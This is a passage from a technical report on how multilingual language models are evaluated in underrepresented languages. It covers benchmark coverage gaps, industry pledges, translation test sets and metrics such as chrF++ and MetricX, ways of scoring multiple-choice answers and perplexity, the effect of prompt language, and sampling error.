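| Average score out of 5 | 2.47 | 0.75 |

The 12% is a single closed model. Eight of the 23 models (35%) have no multilingual results. The three developers that report contamination checks use techniques designed for English, which can miss a translated copy of a test in the training data.

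The team also made a table of the 23 models and the multilingual datasets, and 93% of its cells are empty. The share is high partly because nobody expects a developer to run every test, and it rises as the table includes more datasets. It is more telling that two models rarely share a test. FLORES-200 appears in only four reports, so published scores on it allow a comparison for only 6 of the 253 possible pairs of models.

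A shortage of tests can't be the whole explanation, because developers also leave existing ones unused. They almost never report results on the African suites or on MILU, a natively written test for Indian languages. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained its model on 22 Indian languages, but its reported results seem to come mainly from its own new test, scored by an LLM. The exception is the Aya family of models, whose developers report results in 23 to 70 languages.

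Published reports don't show what companies test in private, so the audit can't establish that developers have no scores in tail languages. But unpublished scores put no outside pressure on a company, and without any scores, its engineers can't tell whether a change helped in those languages. Suppose a developer replaces 1% of the English training text with text in 100 tail languages. The English score drops by 0.2 points, and the model gets much better in those 100 languages. If all the tests are in English, the change looks like a small loss, and the engineers will probably undo it.

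A developer can also say a model supports a language without having a benchmark score for it. Rajaee and colleagues note that Google's Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages, while Global MMLU covers 42. Gemma 3 therefore cannot have a Global MMLU score in roughly 100 of its languages. If the best-known models never appear in a new African benchmark's results, other researchers have less reason to cite it, which weakens the case for building the next one.

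### Two pledges from 2026

At the summit in New Delhi, thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Sarvam, signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Singh and colleagues, the first of the two commitments is to analyse how people use the companies' systems and publish anonymised totals. The second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, so that systems work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Signers also agreed to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for those languages, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

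The second part gives signers wide freedom over what they measure. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments without listing languages or tasks, setting a deadline or providing a way to check compliance. Singh and colleagues describe the promise to publish as covering the usage data, not the test results. A company could probably keep its word by adding one test in one more Indian language. That would be useful to the language's speakers, but South Asia already has far more datasets per language than the Americas.

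Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment a massive step forward, but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent organisations to test models, and companies to publish their own test results periodically. The Microsoft team proposes a standard evaluation card on which a developer must list the test datasets for each language and account for contamination. Such a card would make gaps visible, and would take little work to fill in where tests already exist.

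The second pledge dates from September 2026 and has 60 signatories, including leading AI companies, government ministries, charitable funders and organisations that deploy AI. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the pledge aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in today's models use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. Measurement is one of the pledge's four areas of work, and the signatories promise benchmarks that "measure real gains against the global goal".

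That goal is more definite than the New Delhi text because it has a number and a date. But Gibson's account doesn't list the languages, give interim targets or define what counts as being able to use a tool, so it's unclear whether a chatbot that understands simple questions in Bhojpuri but answers them badly would count. The goal also includes speech, which the text benchmarks described so far don't test.

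Counting people instead of languages also affects which tests come first. Gibson does not explain where the 3.4 billion comes from, but it equals the total number of speakers in classes 0 to 3 on Joshi and colleagues' scale. If those are the people meant, the 47 languages of classes 2 and 3 account for 1.4 billion of them, or 41%. Adding the 222 languages of class 1 brings the share to 71%. The remaining billion people speak 2,191 languages.

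## Why translation can be tested in far more languages than other tasks

Translation tests cover far more languages than most other tests, which stop at a few dozen. The largest covers about 1,560, some 35 times as many as a knowledge test like INCLUDE. The translated sentences are both the questions and the answer key, so nobody has to write anything else. Translators had also already produced versions of one long text, the Bible, in more than 2,000 languages for purposes other than testing computers.

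### One translation per language

Suppose an English sentence has been translated into Lao and Yoruba. To test translation from Lao into Yoruba, a researcher gives the model the Lao sentence and compares its output with the Yoruba one, known as the reference. Swapping the two sentences tests the opposite direction. With $n$ languages there are $n(n-1)$ directions, so 200 languages give 200 × 199 = 39,800, although translators only have to translate the English text 199 times.

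Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, explain that translating sentences separately for thousands of language pairs was infeasible because too few translators can read both languages. They instead used one shared set of sentences, translated into each language, so they could offer a test for Xhosa and Zulu, or for Spanish and Aymara, without finding anyone who translates between the two.

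A translation test costs about as much per language as a test made of questions. At 10 cents a word, translating the roughly 42,000 words of NTREX-128 (described below) costs $4,200 per language, against $6,000 for the 1,000-question test in the earlier example. But for a translation test, nobody has to write questions and wrong answers, or check that each question still has exactly one right answer after translation. The translators need to know two languages well, but they don't need to know chemistry or law.

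The figure of 39,800 overstates the test's coverage, because only 199 of those directions, the ones out of English, start from natively written text. In all the others the model reads a translation, which may be easier or just different. Goyal and colleagues guessed that this hardly matters in low-resource languages, where translation systems still make severe mistakes. Federmann, Kocmi and Xin (2022) ran an automatic quality score over the sentence pairs in *NTREX-128* twice, once with English as the source and once with English as the target. In many languages the pairs with English as the target scored higher, and they recommend using their set only for translation out of English. Few teams run all the directions anyway. Kudugunta and colleagues tested 272 pairs without English out of some 40,000, because the full set would have taken too much computing.

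### The four main test sets

The last column of the table gives the number of language varieties with fewer than 40,000 parallel documents, as Alastruey and colleagues count them.

| Set | Varieties | Test text | Original language | Varieties with very little parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | About 200 | 3,001 sentences | English | 34 |
| NTREX-128 | 128 | 1,997 sentences | English | Not counted |
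| BOUQuET | 275 | 854 sentences | Eight languages other than English | 101 |
| Bible set | About 1,560 | The Gospel of John | Existing translations | 1,293 |

FLORES-200 takes its English sentences from the 101-language version by Goyal and colleagues. A third come from Wikinews, a third from a collection of children's non-fiction, and a third from a travel guide, with three to five consecutive sentences taken from each article. Meta extended the set to 200 languages for the translation project No Language Left Behind, described in *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024). For the 101-language version, reviewers checked a fifth of the sentences in each language and sent the translations back if their quality score fell below 90%.

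That threshold may not have kept out bad translations. Taguchi and colleagues had one native speaker per language check the first 50 sentences in the current version, FLORES+. The speakers judged 27 correct in Asante Twi, 34 in Japanese, 1 in Jinghpaw and 12 in South Azerbaijani. In one English sentence, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up. In the Jinghpaw reference, people are told to organise the houses that blocked the way. A model that translates the sentence correctly loses points against that reference.

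One strict reader and 50 sentences are weak evidence about a language. But Taguchi and colleagues also trained translation models on good, natural Jinghpaw data, and the models did poorly on FLORES+ while improving a lot on a separate test set from the team. Some of the problem comes from the English text. The Jinghpaw reader knew of no widely accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing or a "goal" in football, and no native word for "spring", since Kachin State in Myanmar, where the language is spoken, does not have four seasons.

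NTREX-128 is a Microsoft set of English news translated into 128 languages and variants. Its quality control was broader, with bilingual speakers at a separate company scoring every sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it preserved the meaning. Microsoft sent back any sentence that scored below 50 to be fixed. The set contains only news and covers fewer tail languages than the other three.

*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and Coria Meglioli, 2025) describes a test set that is meant to fix the dependence on English. It was composed in whole paragraphs, first in eight other widely used languages, including Egyptian Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, with measures to keep the text out of training data. Translators also get notes on who is speaking and how formally, because an English "you" does not show whether it refers to one person or several, or to a friend or an official. They can work from whichever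 major language they know best, such as Spanish for K'iche', a Mayan language. Companies that worked only from English delivered lower quality at higher cost, and failed to deliver a significant part of what Meta had ordered. Volunteers and partners translated 18 of the languages, and paid companies did the rest. Even so, the 275 varieties covered are less than 4% of the world's languages.

The Bible set covers many more tail languages, though it too leaves out more than three quarters of the world's languages. Bibles have numbered verses, and translators keep the numbering, so lining up two versions takes almost no work. Alastruey and colleagues set aside the Gospel of John for testing because the Gospels are the most widely translated books and John differs most from the other three. About 30% of its verses still closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. The team also acknowledges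 that models have probably seen the whole Bible in training. The language is often old and formal, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can translate messages or news.

### How chrF++ compares two sentences

The usual score for these sets is chrF++, which Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, built by adding words to the character comparison of chrF. It counts the pieces that the model's output shares with the reference: runs of one to six characters, single words, and pairs of words. For each of these eight kinds of piece, precision is the share of the output's pieces that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's pieces that also occur in the output. $P$ and $R$ are the averages over the eight kinds, and

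$$\text{chrF++} = 100 \times \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With the standard $\beta = 2$, recall counts for twice as much as precision, and the fraction becomes $5PR/(4P+R)$.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat" and the model writes "the cat was sitting". Common implementations ignore spaces when they count characters, which gives these counts:

| Kind of piece | Shared | In the output | In the reference |
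|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 characters | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 characters | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 characters | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 characters | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 characters | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 1 word | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 words | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average of the eight precisions (9/16, 5/15 and so on) is 0.313, and the average of the eight recalls (9/9, 5/8 and so on) is 0.564. The score is 100 × (5 × 0.313 × 0.564) / (4 × 0.313 + 0.564), or about 49.

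If the model writes "the cat ate", the same calculation gives 57, so a wrong translation scores higher than an acceptable paraphrase because it happens to share more letters with the reference. Such errors partly average out over a thousand sentences. chrF++ is attractive for tail languages because it needs only a reference translation and no training data. However, the evidence for it comes from larger languages. When Popović compared the score with human ratings, only translations into English and Russian were available.

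### Learned metrics

A learned metric is a model trained to predict the rating that people would give a translation. It can give credit for a paraphrase, which chrF++ can't. But it has to understand the language, and developers have human ratings for relatively few languages. Federmann and colleagues tried COMET, a learned metric, on all of NTREX-128. In some languages its scores "appear broken", perhaps because COMET was not trained on those languages. Scores for different language pairs were not comparable either.

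Alastruey and colleagues collected human ratings of translations in 161 directions and checked how closely each metric's ranking of the same translations matched the human ranking, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). For translation between languages with at least 50 million parallel sentences each, the learned metric MetricX scored 0.60 and chrF++ scored 0.42. For translation out of those languages into all others, MetricX fell to 0.47 while chrF++ stayed at 0.42, so MetricX lost most of its advantage.

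Many of those "other" languages have millions of parallel sentences, so the results are probably worse for the languages with the least data. The ratings include some very low-resource languages. French to Zarma and English to Plains Cree were among the directions where the metrics agreed least with people, and both had very few good translations. But the ratings cover only 119 language varieties, so more than 1,400 of the languages in the Bible set have none.

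Learned metrics also tend to miss output in the wrong language, even when they have a correct reference. The team therefore multiplied most scores by a language-identification program's confidence that the text was in the requested language. This helped, but it doesn't catch wrong details. In one example, a Swedish sentence about cucumbers became an English one about tomatoes, and the automatic scores penalised the error less than the human rating guidelines would.

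### From 200 to over 400 languages understood

Meta's Omnilingual MT project, presented in March 2026, built two kinds of translation system on Llama 3, the company's openly available language model. OMT-LLaMA is decoder-only and comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The team trained it further on web text in more than 2,000 languages and on Bibles, dictionaries and other translated text. OMT-NLLB is an encoder-decoder with 3 billion parameters. It can translate from almost any language but into only about 250, while OMT-LLaMA can translate into more than 1,000.

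The team reports that these systems increase the number of languages that models can translate into English sufficiently well, from about 200 to over 400. The team couldn't have people rate translations from 1,560 languages, so it estimated the ratings.

Three people rated each translated BOUQuET sentence from 1 to 5 for how much of the meaning it kept. Using the translations into English, the team fitted a curve that predicts the human rating from a MetricX score. The models then translated the Gospel of John into English from each language, and the curve converted the MetricX scores of these translations into predicted ratings. A language counted as understood sufficiently well if its average predicted rating was above 2.5, which roughly means that the core meaning comes through in most sentences.

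By this measure OMT-LLaMA understood 440 languages and OMT-NLLB 416, while NLLB-200, the system from No Language Left Behind, understood 221. With the bar raised to 3.5, which the team calls good, all three understood about 130. The new systems therefore reached a passable level in about 200 more languages than NLLB-200, but a good level in hardly any more.

MetricX is fairly reliable here because it compares English output with an English reference. The Bible is a less reliable test text. A model that has the English Gospel of John in its training data only needs to recognise the verse, and a few names and familiar words may be enough. It could not rely on this to translate a speaker's message about a broken water pump. The count of 440 is therefore more likely too high than too low for everyday text, and the team did not repeat the count on any other kind of text.

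The project's larger language counts are based on a lower standard. Alastruey and colleagues say that the systems translate from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with "non-trivial performance", meaning that the output is better than that of a model that doesn't know the language at all.

### Understanding a language and writing it

Kudugunta and colleagues found that their decoder-only model could get some meaning from languages it could barely write. The Omnilingual MT results show the same gap in much stronger models and many more languages. The table gives chrF++ scores on BOUQuET for OMT-LLaMA and Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model with 27 billion parameters.

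| Parallel documents available | OMT-LLaMA, into English | OMT-LLaMA, out of English | Gemma 3, into English | Gemma 3, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| 1 to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 40.9 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 14.8 |

A chrF++ score in Wolof is not strictly comparable with one in English, because the languages differ in word length and spelling. But Gemma 3 loses 3 points when writing a language with plenty of data and nearly 13 when writing one with very little, and differences in spelling are unlikely to explain that gap.

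Human ratings show the same pattern. For 57 directions, people rated translations from an OMT system and the strongest competing open model on a scale of 1 to 5. The competing models averaged 2.69 when translating from languages with fewer than a million parallel sentences into larger ones, but 1.61 in the opposite direction. The OMT systems averaged 3.26 and 2.99, so targeted training can close most of the gap between directions. These averages exclude several of the hardest directions, which the team dropped after more than 80% of the first ratings were the lowest score.

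On the Bible set, the competing models' translations out of English were close to random for all but roughly 300 to 400 languages. Alastruey and colleagues concede that they did not tune the prompts much, so few-shot examples might have helped. They also can't say in how many of their own 1,200 languages the output is well written, because none of the automatic scores can measure whether a sentence in a tail language is grammatical or natural.

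The gap makes sense because a model that knows Spanish can guess the meaning of much of what it reads in a related language it has hardly seen, as a Spanish speaker can with Catalan. But to write Catalan, it has to know the Catalan words and endings.

A test in only one direction can therefore mislead. *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs* (Diandaru, Susanto and colleagues, 2024) tested the decoder-only model Llama 2 only on translation out of English. It left out translation into English because the English text in FLORES-200 comes from Wikipedia and its sister sites, which the model may have seen in training. It scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. With one example in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version scored below 1 in Igbo, Sinhala and Tamil. It evidently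 couldn't write these languages, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have answered an English question about an Igbo paragraph.

### A letter in Jinghpaw

Suppose a Jinghpaw speaker asks a chatbot, in Jinghpaw, to write to the town office for permission to hold a march on Saturday. The letter should have at most ten lines and propose a starting time that keeps the march off the market road until noon. The march takes an hour to reach that road.

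A translation test checks whether the model can translate sentences like these into English, or English sentences into Jinghpaw. The model needs this ability for the task, unless it knows Jinghpaw without being able to translate it, but the test doesn't check most of what the speaker wants.

Writing the letter requires knowledge, such as which office gives permission and how much notice it expects. In a translation item, the source sentence already contains every fact the answer needs. The letter also requires some reasoning. A march that starts at ten reaches the market road at eleven, so it has to start at eleven or later. A model can translate "at eleven" correctly without being able to work that out, and the chrF++ score of a long sentence would barely change if it said "ten" instead of "eleven".

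Every item in a translation test also comes with the same instruction, to translate a text from one language into another, so the score doesn't measure whether a model can follow other instructions, such as a limit of ten lines. OMT-NLLB, which had the highest average chrF++ on FLORES+ in Meta's comparison, was not trained to follow any instruction except to translate, so it could not attempt the letter. Translation scores may still rise and fall with scores on other tasks, as Issaka and colleagues propose.

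FLORES-200 passages have three to five sentences, and researchers usually score each sentence separately. BOUQuET keeps whole paragraphs, but Alastruey and colleagues found that automatic scores miss problems that appear only across sentences. So if a chatbot addressed an official respectfully in the first line and like a child in the fifth, or changed the day of a march halfway through, its translation score would not show the error.

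## How decoder-only models are scored on tasks with fixed answers

Most tests other than translation have one short correct answer, such as a topic, a number or one of four options. A decoder-only model only calculates how probable each next token is, and researchers have several ways of turning those probabilities into an answer. The method they choose can change a score by more than 20 points, even in English.

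### Fine-tuning an encoder and prompting a decoder

Researchers can train an encoder-only model on labelled English examples of a task (fine-tuning) and then test it in Lao. For a test on news topics, they add a component to the encoder with one numbered slot per topic, say slot 3 for sport. After training it on English sentences, they give the model Lao sentences and count how often the right slot gets the highest value. The slots are the same in every language because they have numbers instead of names, as Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024) point out in *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models*. The only Lao text the test needs is a set of sentences with known topics.

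A decoder-only model needs a prompt, which usually contains an instruction, a few solved examples, the names of the possible topics, the sentence to classify, and a cue such as "Topic:" for the model to continue. If the sentence is in Lao and the instruction is in English, the model has to process an odd mixture of the two languages. Writing the instruction in Lao requires somebody who knows Lao.

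In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) compared encoders with decoders in eight Germanic languages. They fine-tuned the encoders on 1,024 examples per dataset and gave the decoders between 2 and 12 examples in the prompt, drawing new ones for each of ten runs. The encoders did significantly better in several languages despite having far fewer parameters, while the decoders were strongest at answering questions. Because the decoders saw far fewer examples and date from 2024 or earlier, the result is weak evidence about current chatbots. Faroese, the smallest language in the study, had datasets for only two of the four tasks, finding names in a text and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

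### Comparing the probabilities of the answers

If a question comes with a list of options, a researcher can calculate how probable the model considers each option as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable one as its answer. For a prompt $x$ and an option $a$ made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

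A score closer to zero means a more probable option. Every extra token adds a negative number (or at best zero), so long options tend to lose. Length normalisation tries to correct this by dividing by the number of tokens:

$$\text{normalised score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Suppose a passage describes a village where people carry water in hollowed-out gourds, and the question asks what they carry it in. The probabilities in the table are invented.

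| Option | Probability of each token | Whole option | Score | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bucket | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.060 | −2.81 | −1.41 |
| a jar | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.020 | −3.91 | −1.96 |
| a plastic bag | 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.005 | −5.30 | −1.77 |
| a hollowed-out gourd | 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.013 | −4.35 | −0.87 |

Normalisation changes the model's answer from "a bucket", which is wrong, to "a hollowed-out gourd", which is right. The gourd answer scores higher after normalisation because the rest of "hollowed-out" is easy to predict from its first token, which raises the average. If the passage had been about buckets, the same change would have made a right answer wrong.

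Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing an answer's log-probability by its length often over-corrects, creating a bias towards longer answers. The paper proposes an alternative rule that makes an explicit assumption about how probable each answer length is. This rule showed less bias than either of the usual ones.

EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes two other corrections. One divides an answer's log probability by its length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that the score does not depend on how a model splits words into tokens. The other subtracts the log probability of the same answer without the question, which measures how much the question raised the answer's log probability. OpenAI used the second correction for GPT-3 on only three tests, and the only reason it gave was that the correction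 improved the results.

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually produces more tokens for text in tail languages. This affects all four options of a Lao question, so much of the effect cancels out. But if one option is a year or a name in Latin letters, it may take two tokens where the others take twenty, which gives it a large advantage if scores are not normalised for length. Dividing by bytes does not remove the problem, because a Lao character takes three bytes and a Latin letter takes one.

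Researchers can avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt and comparing only the probabilities of their labels. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a contest on Arabic and Islamic culture, compared the probabilities of the letters A to D for this reason. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used the digits 1 to 4 on the reading test Belebele. But the model has to understand that each label stands for an answer, which some models do badly. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show this in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, using English school science questions, nearly all with four options.

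| Model | Accuracy, comparing the answer texts | Accuracy, comparing the letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Falcon-7B seems to know no science when scored only on the answer letters it picks. It does about as well as guessing, which would score about 25%. The models discussed here are from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones handle answer letters better in English. A small base model that a university team has adapted to hundreds of tail languages may still handle them as poorly as Falcon-7B.

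Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) got a strange result in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*. They trained Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 further on text in about 500 languages, with and without paired translations, and tested the four resulting models on SIB-200 by comparing the probabilities of English topic names. Llama 3 scored 61% without the translations and 39% with them, while Llama 3.1 scored 26% without them and 62% with them. All four models had become much better at translating FLORES-200, which supplies the sentences in SIB-200, so a weaker grasp of the languages probably doesn't explain the low scores. Ji and colleagues have no firm explanation, but the prompt and its English labels are plausible causes.

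### Generating an answer and matching it

Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, so outsiders can only ask a question and read the reply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level maths, scored open-weight models by their probabilities and closed ones by the text they generated. Generating text is also closer to how people use a chatbot, but it takes more computing for long answers. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that the model has to produce an answer one token at a time, whereas it can process a ready-made option in a single step.

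A program must then find the answer in the reply and compare it with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Vientiane", the reply "The answer is Vientiane" fails a strict comparison. Nielsen and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models opened with such phrases, and that changing the cue from "Answer" to "Answer in max 3 words" drastically improved the scores. In a tail language, the tester would have to write that cue in the language and check whether the model follows it.

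If a model understands a Lao question but answers in English or Thai, matching also scores a correct answer as 0. In a language without standardised spelling, a correct answer can score 0 because it is spelled differently from the reference answer. Maths tests avoid most of these problems because the answers are numbers, but a program that looks only for the digits 0 to 9 will miss an answer in Lao or Burmese numerals.

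A tester could accept correct answers in other languages, but would then need a way to compare meanings. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) had to check whether a model had chosen an English word that matched a word in another language. Translation software often gave just one translation per word and missed synonyms, so the paper used GPT-4o to rate each pair from 1 to 5, with a manual check of 100 samples. Grading with a model works less well if that model barely knows the language. It takes less work to report the share of replies in the wrong language separately, so that readers can tell a model that didn't understand from one that didn't comply.

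### Measuring the probability of plain text

The third method needs no questions at all. The tester takes ordinary text and measures how well the model predicts it. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 64 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Bits per byte instead divides by the number of bytes $B$ and uses logarithms to base 2:

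$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

If two models both give a 40-byte sentence a probability of $2^{-60}$, they predict it equally well. Suppose the first splits it into 10 tokens, which gives 6 bits per token and a perplexity of $2^6 = 64$, and the second splits it into 20 tokens, which gives 3 bits per token and a perplexity of $2^3 = 8$. The second model looks better only because its tokens are smaller, since both models have 1.5 bits per byte. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* lists bits per character and per-byte perplexity among the earlier remedies for this problem.

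Probability scores are harder to compare across languages than across models. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of automatic graders, measured how well models predicted the same content in 23 languages. The negative log probability of the whole text varied by a factor of 2.6, but the average per token hardly varied. In a less familiar language, the model gives the same content a lower probability, but the tokeniser also splits it into more tokens, so the average per token stays about the same. Judged by perplexity, which is based on that average, the models would seem to handle all 23 languages about equally well.

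Bits per byte is also misleading for comparisons across languages. Khmer needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English for comparable content. A 40-byte English sentence would take about 156 bytes in Khmer, so the same 60 bits of surprise would come to 0.38 bits per byte instead of 1.5. Bits per byte is therefore suited to comparing models in one language. Total surprise on a parallel test set is less distorted for comparisons between languages.

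*Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of plain text as a test in tail languages. The team trained 1,154 small single-language models covering 350 languages. The largest had 125 million parameters and learned from at most a gigabyte of text. They then compared these models with four multilingual models of 4.5 to 10 billion parameters. They gave each model the first half of every FLORES-200 text, so that a multilingual model could recognise the language, and measured the total probability it assigned to the second half. Using the total makes differences between tokenisers irrelevant.

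The team also built a bigram model for each language, which predicts each token only from the one before it, using counts of token pairs. The table shows the number of languages in which the small models and the bigram models predicted the text better than each multilingual model.

| Multilingual model | Languages compared | Goldfish better | Bigram model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 4.5B | 102 | 60 | 24 |
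| XGLM 7.5B | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46 | 32 | 20 |
| MaLA-500 10B | 175 | 111 | 11 |

In 98 of the 204 FLORES-200 varieties, the small Goldfish model beat every multilingual model in the comparison. BLOOM lost to a simple pair-counting model in 20 of the 46 languages it is meant to cover, probably because it had so little training text in some of them. Only 0.07 megabytes of its 1.61 terabytes of training data were in Akan. XGLM 7.5B nearly always beat the small models, but it covers only 30 languages, most of them with plenty of data.

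A model can win this comparison and still write badly. Given the words "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 megabytes continued with "a few years of the most of the most". Grammatical sentences began to appear at 100 megabytes, and Chang and colleagues could find that much text for only 166 of the 350 languages.

A model that predicts text well in a language may still be unable to answer questions in it. On Belebele, where guessing scores 25%, Chang and colleagues' small monolingual models averaged 28%, and small multilingual models scored between 23% and 29%. Scoring the models on plain text showed differences that the reading test did not, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not necessarily predict more specific abilities. Their comparison is also weak evidence about today's much larger models, which have seen far more multilingual text. Errors in the test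 text affect the scores too. If a FLORES-200 reference is written in bad Jinghpaw, a model that has learned good Jinghpaw may get a worse score for giving it a low probability.

### The language of the prompt

Lin and colleagues tested their model on SIB-200 by putting each sentence into the English frame "The topic of the news … is", followed by an English label. They used this frame for every language, so they did not have to translate anything. Poelman and de Lhoneux object that such a prompt uses English like a programming language and tests more than the task. The English instruction in the school-knowledge part of IrokoBench contains a grammatical mistake. To answer an Amharic question there, a model has to follow that instruction, switch from the Latin to the Ethiopic script and know the subject.

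According to Poelman and de Lhoneux, many studies also found that English prompts raise scores, which makes sense because most instruction training is in English. The language of the hidden instruction doesn't matter if the aim is a working news classifier, but prompt language matters for a chatbot because its users write the prompts themselves. Poelman and de Lhoneux therefore want prompts in the target language, though they concede that these are costly.

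Machine translation is a cheap way to get prompts in the language being tested. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023) used Google Translate for this, but noted that translated prompts are generally worse than native ones and that English prompts are also unnatural.

Newer studies find less benefit from English prompts. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) tested three models on three benchmarks, with the system prompt (the general instruction that precedes the conversation) either in English or in the language of the question. English was marginally worse in average accuracy and consistency. *CulturALL* (2026) translated whole questions about cultural situations into English and got an accuracy of 36.40%, 8.08% lower than with the native wording. Translation may have removed cultural cues, so the drop may reflect changes to the questions as well as the change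 of prompt language. Mixing languages may work best for some tasks. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Mondshine and colleagues in which translating only selected parts of a prompt into English generally beat both an all-English and an all-native prompt.

Chen and Jumelet (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. They used MultiBLiMP, which pairs a correct sentence with one that has a wrong verb form, in 101 languages. They compared the probabilities models gave the two sentences with no cue, after an English cue ("The following is a sentence in" plus the language's name), and after the same cue in the language being tested. They also asked the models which sentence was correct. Guessing would score 50%.

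| Models | Sentences alone | English cue | Native cue | Asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, average of six | 81.9% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 70.1% |
| Instruction-tuned models, average of six | 78.3% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B), instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B), instruction-tuned | 76.1% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 82.3% |

Llama 3 beats Gemma 4 on grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign, but scores 25 points lower when researchers ask the models for answers directly. Chen and Jumelet suggest that asking directly tests the ability to follow instructions as well as grammatical knowledge, and they recommend reporting results from several methods.

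They also emphasise that the native cue helped most in low-resource languages, but they measured that gain against no cue at all. The native cue scored only about half a point higher than the English cue on average across all languages, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which language to expect. The native cues were also not all good. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote them and Claude 4.6 Opus checked them, and 13 of the 36 languages with the least data got a substitute, such as a statement that only names the language. Some of these languages, including Gothic and Hittite, are extinct.

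### Sampling error and scores near chance

In those 36 languages, the base models averaged 65% on the sentences alone, compared with 98% in the seven languages with the most data. Scores this low are hard to interpret because they are close to chance and the tests are often small.

Belebele has 900 questions per language. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/900}$, or about 3.3 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 46.7% and 53.3%. The table applies the same formula to other tests, mostly with the item counts that Ji and colleagues list.

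| Test | Languages or varieties | Items per language | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi1500 | 1,507 | 111 | ±9.3 points |
| SIB-200 | 205 | 204 | ±6.9 points |
| Belebele | 122 | 900 | ±3.3 points |
| XCOPA | 11 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| MGSM | 10 | 250 | ±6.2 points |

The two tests with the most languages have the fewest items per language, so the languages that depend on them get the least precise scores. An average over many languages is much more precise (Chen and Jumelet put the standard error of theirs at no more than half a point), but that doesn't help someone who wants to know about one language.

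When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more sensitive than comparing their totals. If model A is right on 60 Belebele questions that model B gets wrong, and B is right on 30 that A gets wrong, A leads by 30 of 900 questions, or 3.3 points. Only the 90 questions on which they differ add uncertainty, so the lead's margin of error is about $1.96 \times \sqrt{90}/900$, or 2.1 points. The lead is therefore probably real, even though the models' separate score ranges, each with a margin of 3.3 points, would overlap.

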